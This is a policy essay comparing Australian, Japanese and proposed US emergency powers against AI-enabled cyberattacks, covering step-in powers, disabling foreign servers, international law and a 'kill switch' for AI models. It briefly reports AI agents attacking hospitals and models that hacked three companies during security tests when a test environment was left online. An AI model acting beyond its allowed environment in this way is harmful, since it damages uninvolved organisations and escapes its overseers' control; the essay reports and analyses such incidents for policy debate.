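Microsoft told Parliament that outsiders who joined the response to an incident halfway through, without knowing the company's systems, could make the incident worse. Industry groups objected that the government could install software on a company's network without prior approval from an independent body. Some cloud companies also worried that a change to their Australian systems could affect customers elsewhere.

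According to Mallesons' *PJCIS recommends splitting critical infrastructure bill in two*, the parliamentary committee that examined the bill advised the government to split it so that the emergency powers could pass quickly and the slower reforms could wait. The government did so, and InnovationAus reports that the first half passed despite industry calls for changes.

The best evidence for the government's side came from Rachel Noble, then head of ASD. She told the committee in June 2021 that ASD had learned from the press of an attack on a well-known company. She said the company brought in lawyers and was slow to share information. After two weeks its network was still down and ASD could offer only general advice. Three months later, attackers got in again.

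Noble's case shows why a government might need to demand information and perhaps give orders. It is weaker evidence for direct intervention, because ASD's problem was that the company would not talk to it. The act only partly addresses Microsoft's warning about outsiders. The Minister must find that an intervention is technically feasible, but would probably rely on ASD for that judgement. An independent engineer could check it, and this need not take long because every step can be done by telephone.

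Five years later, the government is also hearing the opposite complaint. *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026), written for the Home Affairs Minister, found that most respondents thought the act was too slow and reactive to handle emerging threats such as AI-enabled attacks. It suggested that the government examine earlier intervention under Part 3 of the act, a separate power that covers security risks such as a dangerous supplier. Under Part 3, the Minister must first negotiate in good faith and normally give 28 days' notice.

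The Department of Home Affairs argued for faster Part 3 powers in its *Public consultation paper SOCI Act ministerial directions reforms*. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD, 2026) replied that Slay had not examined how well the existing ministerial powers worked, and that the department had not shown it needed more. That criticism is fair, given that the Minister issued no Part 3 directions in 2024–25. A wider consultation in July proposed 21 changes, including extending the definition of a cyber incident to AI and automated systems, according to Maddocks' *Will you be caught by an expanded SOCI for a new era?* (2026).

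### What Japan can collect

Australia's law deals with the victim's computers, while Japan's also covers the attacker's. On 16 May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed two bills that set up what the government calls active cyber defence. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Yoshimasa Hayashi, then chief cabinet secretary, said Japan wanted to equal or exceed the cyber capabilities of the United States and major European countries.

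One Japanese bill lets the government look for attacks in internet traffic. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, so the bill sets strict limits. Officials can collect traffic that passes through Japan between two foreign countries if they would struggle to detect and assess attacks in other ways. They can collect traffic between Japan and another country if they need to analyse communications with particular foreign systems to detect threats to Japan. Telecommunications companies may have to help by connecting equipment to their networks (Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025)). Infrastructure companies can also agree to share their own traffic.

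These powers do not let officials collect traffic that stays within Japan or read the content of messages. Software picks out technical details linked to attacks, such as internet addresses, times and commands sent to machines, and the government must delete the rest. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* warns that the distinction between content and technical details is weakening, because AI can infer a good deal about people from the technical details alone.

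The ban on collecting domestic traffic also makes it harder to detect attackers who hide behind hijacked home routers, as Volt Typhoon did in the United States. If hackers did the same in Japan, officials could not collect the traffic between a router in Osaka and a hospital in Kyoto without the hospital's agreement. They would have to spot the hackers' commands to the router as the commands entered the country.

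### When Japan can disable a server

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, the other bill changed 18 existing laws, including those that govern the police and Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces. Specially appointed police officers can now act against a server that someone is using, or seems about to use, for a cyberattack, if the danger is urgent and leaving the server alone risks serious harm to people's lives, health or property. The officers can tell the server's manager to deal with the threat, or enter the server over the internet and delete the attackers' software themselves. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.

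Japan's military has a narrower role than its police. The prime minister can order the military to act with the police against an attack from abroad that appears highly organised and planned, if the response needs the military's special skills or information. This power would suit an attack by a foreign intelligence agency better than one by an ordinary criminal gang.

Japan's new independent Cyber Communications Oversight Commission must approve the collection of traffic and the disabling of servers. The prime minister appoints its members with parliament's consent. If the police or military have no time to ask, they can disable a server first and tell the commission afterwards. AI agents that move within minutes could make this exception routine, and the commission would then review most operations only after they happened. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada doubts how independent the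 commission will be.

Japan's laws take effect in stages. The government had until November 2026 to bring the powers to disable servers into force, and planned to do so on 1 October. It has until late 2027 to start collecting traffic, within the two and a half years given in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*. Until collection starts, the police and military will have to find hostile servers mainly through victims' reports, other countries and their own investigations. No Japanese operation against a foreign server appears to have become public by early December.

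### What international law allows

Servers used to attack Japan are often in other countries. Disabling them raises a difficult objection about sovereignty, a country's exclusive right to exercise government power on its own territory. Critics quoted in *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025), from Japan Press Weekly, which covers the Japanese Communist Party, argue that disabling one could count as a pre-emptive act of war. That objection is weaker in most cases, because deleting a program from a rented server causes nothing like the death and destruction of an armed attack.

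Japanese police cannot search an office in Amsterdam without Dutch permission, but countries disagree about whether police also need permission to enter a computer there over the internet. Britain has argued since 2018 that remote access does not by itself violate a separate rule of sovereignty. Japan said in 2021 that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even if it does not amount to unlawful interference in another country's affairs, so by its own reading it will sometimes need a justification for entering computers abroad.

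The simplest justification is consent, and the other two come from the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a country takes to make another country stop breaking the law. The other country must be responsible for a breach, and the response must be proportionate and not involve force. The victim must normally first demand that the other country stop, though it can take urgent steps to protect itself.

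A country can plead necessity even when no one is to blame for the danger it faces. Breaking a rule must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the country affected. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the plea exists but rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to abandon a dam project on the Danube, because the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain and it had other ways of dealing with them.

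### Thirty rented servers

Suppose AI agents are encrypting patient records at hospitals around Osaka, and have reached four hospitals in two hours. Investigators trace the agents to 30 servers in the Netherlands rented with a stolen credit card, but nobody knows who the operator is.

Japan should first call the Dutch police and the company that rents out the servers. If the Dutch government agrees to a Japanese operation, or the company switches the servers off, sovereignty is no longer an issue.

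Japan could not rely on countermeasures here, because they can be taken only against a country and the attackers are unknown criminals. Japan could take them against the Netherlands only if the Dutch government had broken a duty of its own, perhaps by knowingly letting the attack continue. Dutch officials who heard about the servers an hour ago have not done that. If Japan later proved that Russia's government was behind the attack, it could take countermeasures against Russia, but those would not excuse a breach of Dutch sovereignty.

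Necessity could justify action by Japan, depending on what the Dutch police say on the telephone. Working hospitals are clearly an essential interest, and the danger is immediate. If the police can cut off the servers within the hour, Japan has another way to stop the attack and the plea fails. If they say they must wait until Monday for a court order while another hospital loses its records every half hour, Japan has a strong case.

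The operation would also have to be narrow. A single machine can serve many customers, so wiping all 30 could destroy the files of people unconnected to the attack. If one also ran a Dutch ambulance dispatch system, disabling it could seriously harm an essential Dutch interest. Deleting only the attackers' software would be much easier to defend. The justification ends when the attack stops, so Japan could not use it to go back a week later and collect evidence.

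AI makes parts of the case for intervening easier to argue, because a faster attack leaves less time for alternatives. It also makes intervention less useful, because the operator could rent new servers in Brazil within minutes and Japan would have to start again with a different government. Japan would gain more time if the 30 servers were running the AI model, since the operator would need to find other machines with specialised chips.

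### What each law would add in the United States

In the hypothetical weekend attack on the United States, an Australian-style action direction would let an official order the company hosting patient records to disconnect, and that one order could protect hundreds of hospitals. The official would first have to find that the company was unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. The company would dispute that finding because it believes it has already removed the attackers.

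The law would help the 200 water utilities much less, because they need technicians more than orders. The Australian Minister must also name each company that receives an order and cannot issue one to all water utilities at once, for example. Naming each company would be slow in an attack with more than 270 victims. A depleted CISA could step in at only a few of the victims, and federal orders would still not cover the five state governments.

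A law like Japan's would give the United States a way to act against a foreign server before anyone knows who is using it. Neither the 2018 American law on military cyber operations nor the FBI's clean-ups provide this. The American military has other authority to act abroad, so the law would mainly change who can act and who oversees them. Civilian police could act under published conditions, and an independent commission would review each operation. The law's traffic collection powers would add little because American intelligence agencies already have broad powers to collect foreign communications.

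Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give regulated companies orders on national security grounds. A German law in force since December 2025 lets the national cybersecurity agency order important companies to fix weaknesses.

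## The argument for more authority, premise by premise

Australia's law gives officials power over a victim's computers, Japan's law gives police power over an attacker's computers, and the US restrictions of 2026 applied to AI models. Advocates of more government authority in cyber emergencies often argue for all three together, but an argument that supports one may not support the others.

| Power | Acts on | Who acts | Speed | Check | Cannot reach |
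|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grid emergency order | Victims: power companies | Energy Secretary, after the president declares an emergency | No hearing needed first | Lapses after 15 days unless the president extends it | Most local power lines; other industries |
| FBI clean-up | Victims: hacked private computers | FBI agents | Six weeks at best | A judge approves first | Computers abroad or not yet hacked |
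| Australian step-in power | Victims: critical infrastructure companies | Government specialists, after three ministers agree | Possibly one evening | Oversight by Parliament and an inspector-general; no judge | The attacker |
| Japanese server law | Attackers' servers, including abroad | Police, sometimes with the military | At once in urgent cases | Independent commission, which may hear afterwards | Servers nobody has found |
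| US export control letter | AI models | Commerce Department | Hours | A lawsuit afterwards | Downloaded copies; most internal tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | AI models | Homeland Security Secretary | Only after an incident | Court review afterwards | Downloaded copies; possibly internal tests |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposed) | AI models | Commerce Secretary | At once if the risk is imminent | Court review of final orders only | Downloaded copies |

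How quickly an order takes effect depends partly on the company that receives it. In June the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply with an order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Kill Switch Act would not give officials direct access to a developer's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so the company's own engineers would have to carry out the shutdown.

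In every major case from 2021 to 2026, the attackers were well into their attacks before anyone able to stop them understood what was happening. But the cases differ in what would have stopped them. Shutting down a model could have ended the Hugging Face breach, but it would not have helped Nevada or Costa Rica, whose attackers did not need one. Government technicians might have found the intruders in Nevada's network, but they could not have stopped agents running on OpenAI's computers.

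The general argument for more authority has four premises: AI makes incidents that cross state and national borders more likely, the victims cannot contain these incidents alone, existing powers leave gaps that matter, and new powers would work and do less harm than they prevent. The argument supports a new power only if all four premises hold for that power. Costa Rica's experience shows that victims need help, and the Hugging Face breach shows that no official had clear authority to order a halt, but together they do not make a case for either a step-in power or a kill switch.

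### AI makes cross-border incidents more likely

Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX in at least 14 countries is the best evidence for this premise. Accidents add to the risk. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

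A sceptic can point out that WannaCry spread around the world without any AI, and that the agencies studying ARTEX found familiar methods. The most impressive test results also come from an artificial setting. AISI's Zero Energy network had no human defenders, and it lacked the cloud services that most real companies rely on.

The premise is about how often such incidents happen, so more attacks using known methods would support it. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by AI agents nearly tripled between September and October, though some of that rise may come from defenders looking harder. Attackers may also move beyond known methods. Help Net Security reports that the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. There is strong evidence that AI lets attackers break into many organisations at once,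 but the evidence for a single AI-driven attack that cripples a country comes only from simulations and forecasts.

### The victims cannot contain them alone

Costa Rica, which had to rely on friendly governments, is the best case for this premise. Nevada also needed outside help, but it recovered with contractors it had lined up in advance and didn't have to be given orders, which makes it a harder case for advocates of more federal power.

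That kind of recovery depends on help being available from outside the emergency. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, notes in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that the United States has long dealt with disasters by sending crews from unaffected regions. An AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once and leave no region to send them. Franco therefore wants communities to prepare to look after themselves, with local stockpiles and ways of working without computers.

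Franco's point supports the premise, but it is mostly a reason to train more responders and keep backups. It clearly justifies only one order, telling response firms which victims to help first, and the Defense Production Act already allows that.

### Existing powers leave gaps that matter

The most useful real example is the Australian company that was slow to share information with the government's cyber agency while the company's network was down. Australia had no general power at the time to demand information from such a company, and the United States still has no such power over hospitals or the companies that host their records.

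The objection is that governments have hardly used the powers they already have, such as grid emergency orders and the federal cyber response fund. Most federal agencies also missed the deadline in a binding CISA directive. The grid power may have gone unused because there was no grid emergency, so its lack of use is weak evidence about whether the government needs a similar power over hospitals. The missed deadline is more worrying, because a new power to give orders would have the same weakness if nobody enforced it.

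The widest gap concerns what companies do with models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski believe much of the near-term risk comes from how companies contain and use models, while governments have concentrated on the terms of public release. Officials also have no reliable way to learn about such dangers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to hear and miss whatever companies conceal. A company that found a dangerous ability in its model might keep quiet if telling the government could lead to a ban.

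A duty to report would fill part of this gap without giving anyone the power to shut anything down. It would make every power in the table more effective, because officials would find out about problems sooner. It also fits the argument in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to deal with advanced AI before they know exactly what they will need it for.

### New powers would work and cost less than the harm

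The PlugX clean-up is the best evidence that a government power can work with tolerable side effects. The FBI removed the malware from thousands of computers without any publicly known damage. But the operation was slow, and it is evidence only for a power to clean up infected computers. There is no public case of a government order to an AI company preventing an attack.

Suppose that an order to switch off a model for two weeks would cost its users $150 million, and officials fear an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. If the attackers could do little without that model, the order might prevent 90% of the damage, or $900 million. The order would then be worth giving if the attack is more than about 17% likely.

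If the attackers could easily switch to another model, the order might prevent only 10% of the damage. It would save at most $100 million, so it would not be worth giving even if officials were certain the attack was coming. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether attackers have a substitute. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is whether a model would contribute to the damage, which it could do even if attackers had a substitute.

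### Models and tools that nobody can switch off

AISI describes open-weight models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that restrictions can only be temporary because rivals soon catch up. The same is true of tools, as copies of ARTEX spread after its developer took down the original.

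Supporters reply that a temporary restriction still buys time. When British and American government testers gave models 41 Chrome browser vulnerabilities, the leading American models built exploits that took full control in 20 cases. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, never did, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

How long withholding a model delays an attack depends on the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes how far open models lag behind closed ones, how long a particular attacker takes to find a substitute, and how quickly defenders put protection in place. A spy agency with its own models might lose nothing when a commercial model becomes unavailable, while a novice might have to wait for the next open-weight release. The delay helps a water utility only if somebody installs its patches in the meantime.

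A stronger defence of restrictions is that ordinary criminals lack the skill to get much out of weaker models. In tests reported in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AI found all nine target vulnerabilities with software that experts had spent months designing, and none without it. But according to the paper, spies and organised criminals have such experts, and anyone can use the software once somebody publishes it. ARTEX confirmed this two months later.

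Open-weight models still need computers to run on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system that is confined to data centres as relatively simple, whoever made the model. Few people own the hardware to run a large model, so many attackers have to rent it. An order to a cloud company could therefore stop some attacks that an order to an AI developer could not. This power over attackers' computers would be closer to Japan's law than to the Kill Switch Act. It would fail against groups that run models on their own machines, as Vapor Panda may have done.

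*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that banning open-weight models would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed one to analyse the July attack.

### Governments create danger too

WannaCry is the clearest example of a government making an attack worse. The NSA had discovered the vulnerability in Windows and, according to press reports, used it to spy for more than five years before telling Microsoft. By then somebody had obtained the agency's exploit. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. WannaCry used it in May, and NotPetya used it, among other methods, in June.

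The NSA's secrecy about the exploit left every Windows user exposed for years, including American hospitals, and the agency failed to keep the secret. Its defenders can fairly say that the exploit produced valuable intelligence and that many WannaCry victims had not installed a patch released two months before the attack.

This objection applies to some powers much more than others. The government can order a network disconnected without holding any exploits, but it may need a stock of them to break into attackers' servers. An early look at what AI companies discover would give the NSA a much larger stock. The step-in power carries a related risk, because software that officials install on a hospital's network gives attackers another thing to break into.

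Since 2017 the US government has published rules under which agencies discuss whether to reveal a vulnerability or keep it for their own use. Those rules allow long secrecy, which AI makes harder to justify. Different AI users are already finding the same vulnerabilities, so if a government keeps one secret for five years, others will probably find it too. A short deadline for telling the software's maker, with exceptions that an outside body reviews, would reduce the danger. Even then, the government would briefly hold unpatched vulnerabilities.

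### Abuse, favouritism and improvised rules

Officials could use emergency powers to punish companies they dislike. The restrictions on Anthropic raised this suspicion but did not prove it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think model approval may have depended at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* objects that a few people acted in private, based on reports the public could not see.

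Improvised decisions can also become permanent policy. As Hoefer argues, each enforcement decision sets a precedent, and together the precedents can work like a rule that nobody debated.

The risk of abuse is a reason to limit powers, but a weak reason to leave the law unchanged. The government withdrew Anthropic's models under a law written for other purposes, and it could do so again if Congress passed nothing. A statute that named one decision-maker, set out the evidence required and ruled out other routes could leave officials with less freedom than they have now, though a vague one would give them more.

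The type of abuse to guard against also depends on the target. Officials inside a hospital's network might read patients' records, and officials who can enter foreign servers might use that power to spy. Officials with power over AI models can choose which companies may sell their main products.

### Whether officials can do it well

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says it is "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use a kill switch law to stop an intrusion. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say most agencies lack AI expertise. The main exception is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, which the Atlantic Council says is underfunded and has no confirmed director.

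Companies are not always quick or competent either. OpenAI had better information than any official in June and July, but its staff let the tests continue.

How much skill officials need depends on which power they are using. Deciding that a company must halt a model takes good evidence and judgement, but the company does the technical work. Repairing a pump controller takes knowledge that perhaps only the operator or manufacturer has. The objection is therefore much more serious for Australia's step-in power than for a power to halt a model. Disabling a foreign server falls in between, because the police must be sure that they have the right machine and will not harm its other users.

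If civilian agencies cannot do this work, spy agencies and the military are likely to take it over. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that those agencies tend towards secrecy and central control and have limited experience of regulating companies at home.

### The case for resilience first

Some critics think governments should pursue resilience, the ability to withstand a shock, adapt and recover, instead of more authority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In March, RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, similarly argued for making resilience the central goal of AI policy.

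Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the reasoning at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Limits on who can have a dangerous model are a single barrier, and if they fail, nothing else protects a target such as a hospital. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Nothing comparable stops another country from building a capable model within months. To keep these limits working, a government would have to restrict more and more models, and eventually what researchers may publish. Better defences work regardless of who the attacker is or which model they use.

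Kapoor and Narayanan also point to history. Automated tools that anyone could download have long been able to find vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match, but defenders adopted them too, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a bad period, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that government help might have reduced the harm.

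The analogy is only partly convincing. The older tools found flaws, while an AI agent can also choose what to do next inside someone else's network. The analogy also does little to reassure a school district, which cannot wait for the balance to recover. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restrictions might help in the short run.

They acknowledge that the main weakness of their proposal is that resilience requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of local bodies to cooperate, which the US government is not good at. MeriTalk reported that Moira Bergin, a Democratic staff director on the House Homeland Security Committee, gave a political reason for this at a panel on 2 December. She said politicians like voters to see what they have paid for, and it is hard to hold a ribbon-cutting for security licences.

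Resilience does not always mean less government power. The shared-risk example in the section on Nevada and Costa Rica showed that organisations may all neglect security unless somebody pays or requires them to improve it. Money also would not make a supplier disconnect if it wrongly believed it had removed the attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge whether an intervention is "extraordinary" by asking whether it restricts people before any harm has happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June letter to Anthropic did all three. The FBI's clean-ups burden innocent owners, but they follow a real break-in and need a judge's approval. A power to halt a model that is already attacking somebody would fare well on this test if Congress created it and limited it to that situation. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore strong against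 licensing every capable model but much weaker against narrow emergency powers.

Spending on resilience also helps when there is no attack. The Transportation Secretary said a badly configured router caused a nationwide halt to flights shortly before Bergin spoke. A working fallback would help an airport whatever the cause of an outage, while a kill switch for AI models would be useless in a case like this.

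### What safeguards can fix

Narrow triggers protect best against abuse. The Atlantic Council's article proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a widely used model. That requirement would have made the June letter difficult to issue, since nobody had publicly shown harm. But it would also stop officials from acting on good evidence of an imminent attack. A lower threshold for brief, mild measures would handle that case better.

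Expiry dates limit mistakes if renewing an order is harder than letting it lapse. The Atlantic Council's proposal would end an emergency order after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. Australia's 20-day limit is shorter but weaker in this respect, because the minister can issue a new authorisation as soon as the old one ends.

Judges can protect companies only by acting in time. The June restrictions ended before a court could do much about them. A judge could usually approve a clean-up or a step-in by telephone before it begins, and review a more urgent order within days.

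Published reports help guard against favouritism because companies can compare how they were treated. The same proposal would send the written finding to congressional committees within 48 hours and make the criteria for restrictions public. It would also separate the technical judgement from the order by allowing the Commerce Department's export control bureau to act only on a written finding by CAISI. That would partly answer the objection about skill, if Congress paid for enough staff. One drawback, according to the article, is that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if it can lead to a restriction. Some details must also stay secret until a patch exists, so the public would sometimes get the full account months later.

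Having to pay compensation would make officials consider the cost of being wrong. The government already has to pay owners when it takes over communications networks in an emergency, but Anthropic's customers had no comparable guarantee in June. Paying every company that received an order would reward careless developers. Under a fairer rule, the government would compensate customers and bystanders for serious losses, and the company only if a later review found the order unjustified. A hospital would also be more willing to let officials in if it knew who would pay for a broken scanner.

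None of these safeguards affects a downloaded model. They can reduce the danger from exploits that governments keep secret, but cannot remove it while spy agencies have reasons to keep such exploits secret. They also do not add technicians, so a water utility lawfully ordered to disconnect its controllers would still need people to run the pumps by hand.
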